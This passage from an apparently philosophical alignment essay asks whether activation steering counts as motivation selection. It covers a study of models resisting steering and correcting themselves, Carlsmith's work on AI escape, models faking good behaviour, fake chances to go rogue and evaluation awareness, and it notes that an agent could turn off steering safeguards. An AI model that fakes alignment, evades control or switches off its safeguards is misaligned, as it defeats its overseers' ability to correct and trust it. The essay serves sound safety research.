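A fixed vector differs because it is the same list of numbers for every prompt and contains no information about the model's situation. If adding it made a model look for honest work in one setting and admit its mistakes in another, the model would have to supply everything needed to fit the behaviour to each setting. The single vector that Hewitt used for four tasks indirectly supports this, because its effects depended heavily on the later layers.

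As a rough rule, the more the controller has to watch and adjust, the more of the motive belongs to the controller. Capping is an intermediate case, because the software checks every activation but applies the same limit each time. Computing a new contrast vector for each question involves more outside work, though most of that work is the same model reading two extra prompts.

Harry Frankfurt has a different idea of ownership. He thinks we are persons because we can have desires about our own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. On this approach, one would ask whether a steered model wants to keep the motive the vector gives it, and whether the unsteered model would agree to have it. The first question is of limited use if the vector also affects the answer. Both questions rely on a model's reports about itself, which may only reflect how the question is worded.

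Whether a motive is the system's own matters to a safety engineer mainly because it affects what can go wrong. Motivation selection is appealing because a system with good motives doesn't need an external safeguard. If the system behaves well only while separate software keeps adding a vector, that software is a kind of external safeguard. Someone could steal the weights and run them without it, a bug could disable it, or an agent with enough access could turn it off. These risks are usually associated with capability control, and storing a fixed vector in the weights removes some of them.

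### An aim that survives the steering

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it probably won't break if dropped. Philosophers say the foam *masks* the glass's disposition to break. Steering might mask a model's motives in the same way, leaving an old aim intact but keeping it from affecting behavior. If so, the model should sometimes pursue that aim again while the vector is still in place.

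This does happen, at least with small aims. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate probabilities, while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, the researchers added a vector for body positions, which led Llama 3.3 70B to answer the probability question by talking about standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

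The experiment worked as follows:

1. Take one of 38 "explain how" questions and a random sparse autoencoder feature that has nothing to do with it.
2. Add the feature's direction to the residual stream at one layer for every token the model writes. Set its strength so that first attempts score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers.
3. Have another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divide each response into attempts wherever the steered model openly starts again, and score each attempt.
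4. Count the responses in which the last attempt beats the first.

Llama 3.3 70B openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and improved on its first attempt in about half of these, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on a first attempt less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a second attempt. Vectors made by contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Recovery was most common at a steering strength slightly below the researchers' standard setting, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to correct itself.

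One explanation for why a steered model corrects itself is that it monitors its internal states and detects the steering. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model detects from the text it has just written that it is off topic. They gave an unsteered copy the opening of a steered response and let it continue. The copy corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. The text alone is therefore enough for a model to detect the mistake.

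It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In 447 cases of recovery, the researchers scored the relevance of the text after the correction and of two other steered continuations. The text after the correction scored 54.5. A steered continuation scored 30.4 when it followed good on-topic text of matching length, and 8.7 when it followed nothing. Having relevant text to continue from explains about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model that counteracts the vector.

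There is some evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features of similar activity left it at 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. But about half of the 26 are more active on off-topic text and half less, and the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

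On the action-based theory, the behaviour looks like a modest form of persisting motive. The model is disposed to answer the question, and when something diverts it, it gets back to the question by taking a step it would never otherwise need. It can have this motive even though it notices the problem by reading its own text. A waiter who hears himself recommending the wrong dish and corrects himself still does so because he wants to recommend the right one.

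The study is limited evidence about editing motives, however, because its vectors introduced distracting topics and weren't meant to change the model's aims. A topic can hardly replace the aim of answering a question. The study also counts only open corrections, so it would miss a model that returned to the question without saying so, and Llama made no successful open correction in more than 96% of responses. It tested five models from two families, too few to tell whether size, design or training made Llama 3.3 70B different. The paper cites a 2025 result by Ali and colleagues that contrastive activation addition gets weaker as models grow, which would fit resistance increasing with size. But larger models were easier to steer in the study of 512 concepts.

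McKenzie and colleagues leave open what happens when the steering concerns honesty, harmful content or evaluation awareness, an experiment that would bear directly on motives. If a model steered towards deceit wrote a false report and then stopped to correct it because it shouldn't lie, its honesty would have survived the steering. If it never corrected itself, and also passed up easier and less obvious ways of telling the truth, that would be some evidence that the steering had replaced the motive.

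Resistance alone wouldn't settle the matter either, because an old motive can survive alongside a new one. A dieter who reaches for a cake and then puts it back wanted the cake. On the action-based account, the stronger of two desires is the one that wins when they conflict and all else is equal. A vector could therefore add a real motive that is weaker than an old one. To show this, researchers would need evidence that the model pursues the new aim by different means and that this aim sometimes loses to the old motive.

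The result complicates any plan to steer for safety, since the model cannot distinguish a helpful vector from a hostile one. An instruction to stop and get back on track after drifting off topic raised Llama's rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such an instruction might protect a model against sabotage of its activations, but it might equally weaken its developer's own steering. Training for resistance seems harder. A smaller Llama trained on examples of self-correction started again more often, but its attempts succeeded no more often than before.

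### Which of Bostrom's methods steering resembles

An edit made to keep a model safe would meet the broad definition of motivation selection in the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* if it changed what the model wants. But steering doesn't fit any of Bostrom's four forms of motivation selection well.

Direct specification comes closest in one respect, because the makers of a steering vector choose its content themselves. But while people can read a rule such as "never deceive a customer" and look for loopholes, a vector for honesty is a list of thousands of numbers, and its makers find out what they have specified by testing it.

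Domesticity describes what a system's goals should be like, and a vector against power-seeking, training or a written rule could each serve that aim. Indirect normativity would require the system to work out what it ought to value, and adding a vector doesn't make it do that. Activation capping resembles augmentation because both rely on a character that is already decent, but capping doesn't make the Assistant smarter.

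Steering fits Bostrom's four forms poorly because they are mostly about where good goals come from and what they contain. Steering is a technique for getting something into a network, whatever its content. In principle, one could use it to carry out direct specification or domesticity, just as one could use training.

Bostrom's two classes also seem to imply different timing. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* describes the control problem as one that engineers face when they create a superintelligence, or the system that will become one. This fits the idea that the makers set the motives first and then rely on them, while boxes, tripwires and incentives keep working as the system runs. A run-time edit aimed at motives would have the target of motivation selection but the timing of capability control.

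Bostrom did not rule this out. Later in *Superintelligence*, he considers adjusting the motives of an emulated human brain with the digital equivalent of drugs, which is similar to adding a vector for calm. The definition of motivation selection doesn't specify timing, so a late edit can still count. But the assumption leaves out the possibility that a system's motives depend on continuing support from its makers.

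### Motives where nobody can test them

Newer work on alignment worries less about labels and more about whether a system will behave when it matters. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the newer version of his analysis of motivation control, starts from what he calls dangerous inputs. These are situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue, for instance by escaping its makers' control. Nobody can safely test how it will behave there, and a failure may allow no second attempt. His approach has four steps:

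1. Get the AI to follow instructions on inputs that are safe to test, with accurate ways of judging whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this behaviour to mislead its makers.
3. Make sure that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

He thinks the first three are very hard and the second probably the hardest. The fourth looks easier to him, because ordinary instructions already exclude things like killing people and sabotaging research.

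Using steering to give a model better motives runs into a problem at the third step. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transfer best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaves similarly, and a dangerous input is likely to be one where it behaves differently. Carlsmith suggests practising on safe cases. If an AI has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins, its makers can first hold back examples involving fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and see whether its good behaviour extends to each group. Researchers could test steering the same way, by making a vector in some settings and trying it in others. But a real chance to seize power may be unlike any case they were able to hold back.

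The second step is also a problem for steering. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that telling a deceptive model to be honest may not work, so a developer might try steering instead. But contrastive activation addition, the usual method, needs examples of the behaviour and its opposite. Developers may not know any input that makes the model deceive, so the method is hardest to use in the cases where they most need it.

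Steering looks more promising as a way of finding out a model's motives. Carlsmith discusses giving an AI a fake chance to go rogue and watching what it does. A clever AI may see through the fake, but tools that alter its picture of the world might make the deception more convincing. Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness is an early and crude attempt at this. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should count on such methods, and Anthropic's results give one reason for caution, since the vectors may have weakened some of the model's ethical reasoning along with its suspicion that it was being tested.

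Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also challenges the thin sense of motive, which concerns bringing about outcomes. It argues that the motives that matter most for safety are motives to reject rogue options, and that these apply mainly to actions. A person who won't steal, for example, isn't necessarily trying to reduce the amount of theft in the world. If developers need that kind of motive, an edit that made a model reliably turn down certain actions could count as motivation selection even if the model never made an effort to bring about any outcome.

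This makes the refusal experiments look only slightly more relevant. A model with a motive to reject theft would refuse it however it was described, even when it was one small step in a long task. Adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests as well, so it doesn't pick out a class of actions to reject. Steering towards the Assistant does somewhat better, because the model often gave a harmless answer in place of a harmful one. Nobody has tested whether it would also turn down a real opportunity to go rogue.

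In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith treats control over an AI's options as a separate way of preventing rogue behaviour. Like Bostrom's division, his has no obvious place for false beliefs, since the misled maze agent kept all its options and its desire for cheese.

### Steering in released models

No developer appears to have said publicly that it steers a released model in ordinary use. Anthropic has described steering its models in safety tests and research. In a temporary demonstration in 2024, it also let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. That version kept bringing up the bridge whatever the subject.

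Goedecke gives plausible reasons why companies don't use steering more. A laboratory can train a model to behave differently, and a user can ask for shorter answers. He is also sceptical that anyone will find a vector for something as complex as intelligence, because intelligence might involve almost the whole model.

People who run open models on their own machines have more freedom. DwarfStar 4, a program for running DeepSeek V4 Flash locally, has steering built in, though in May 2026 it did little more than adjust how wordy the model is. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents an IBM toolkit for applying, combining and comparing steering methods. Such tools make it easier for others to steer a model, but they aren't evidence that any developer steers the models it sells.

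Companies don't have to disclose whether they steer a model's activations, and an outsider would find it hard to check. A developer could store a fixed steering vector in a model's weights before release, and a user who sees only the model's text couldn't tell the result from ordinary training.
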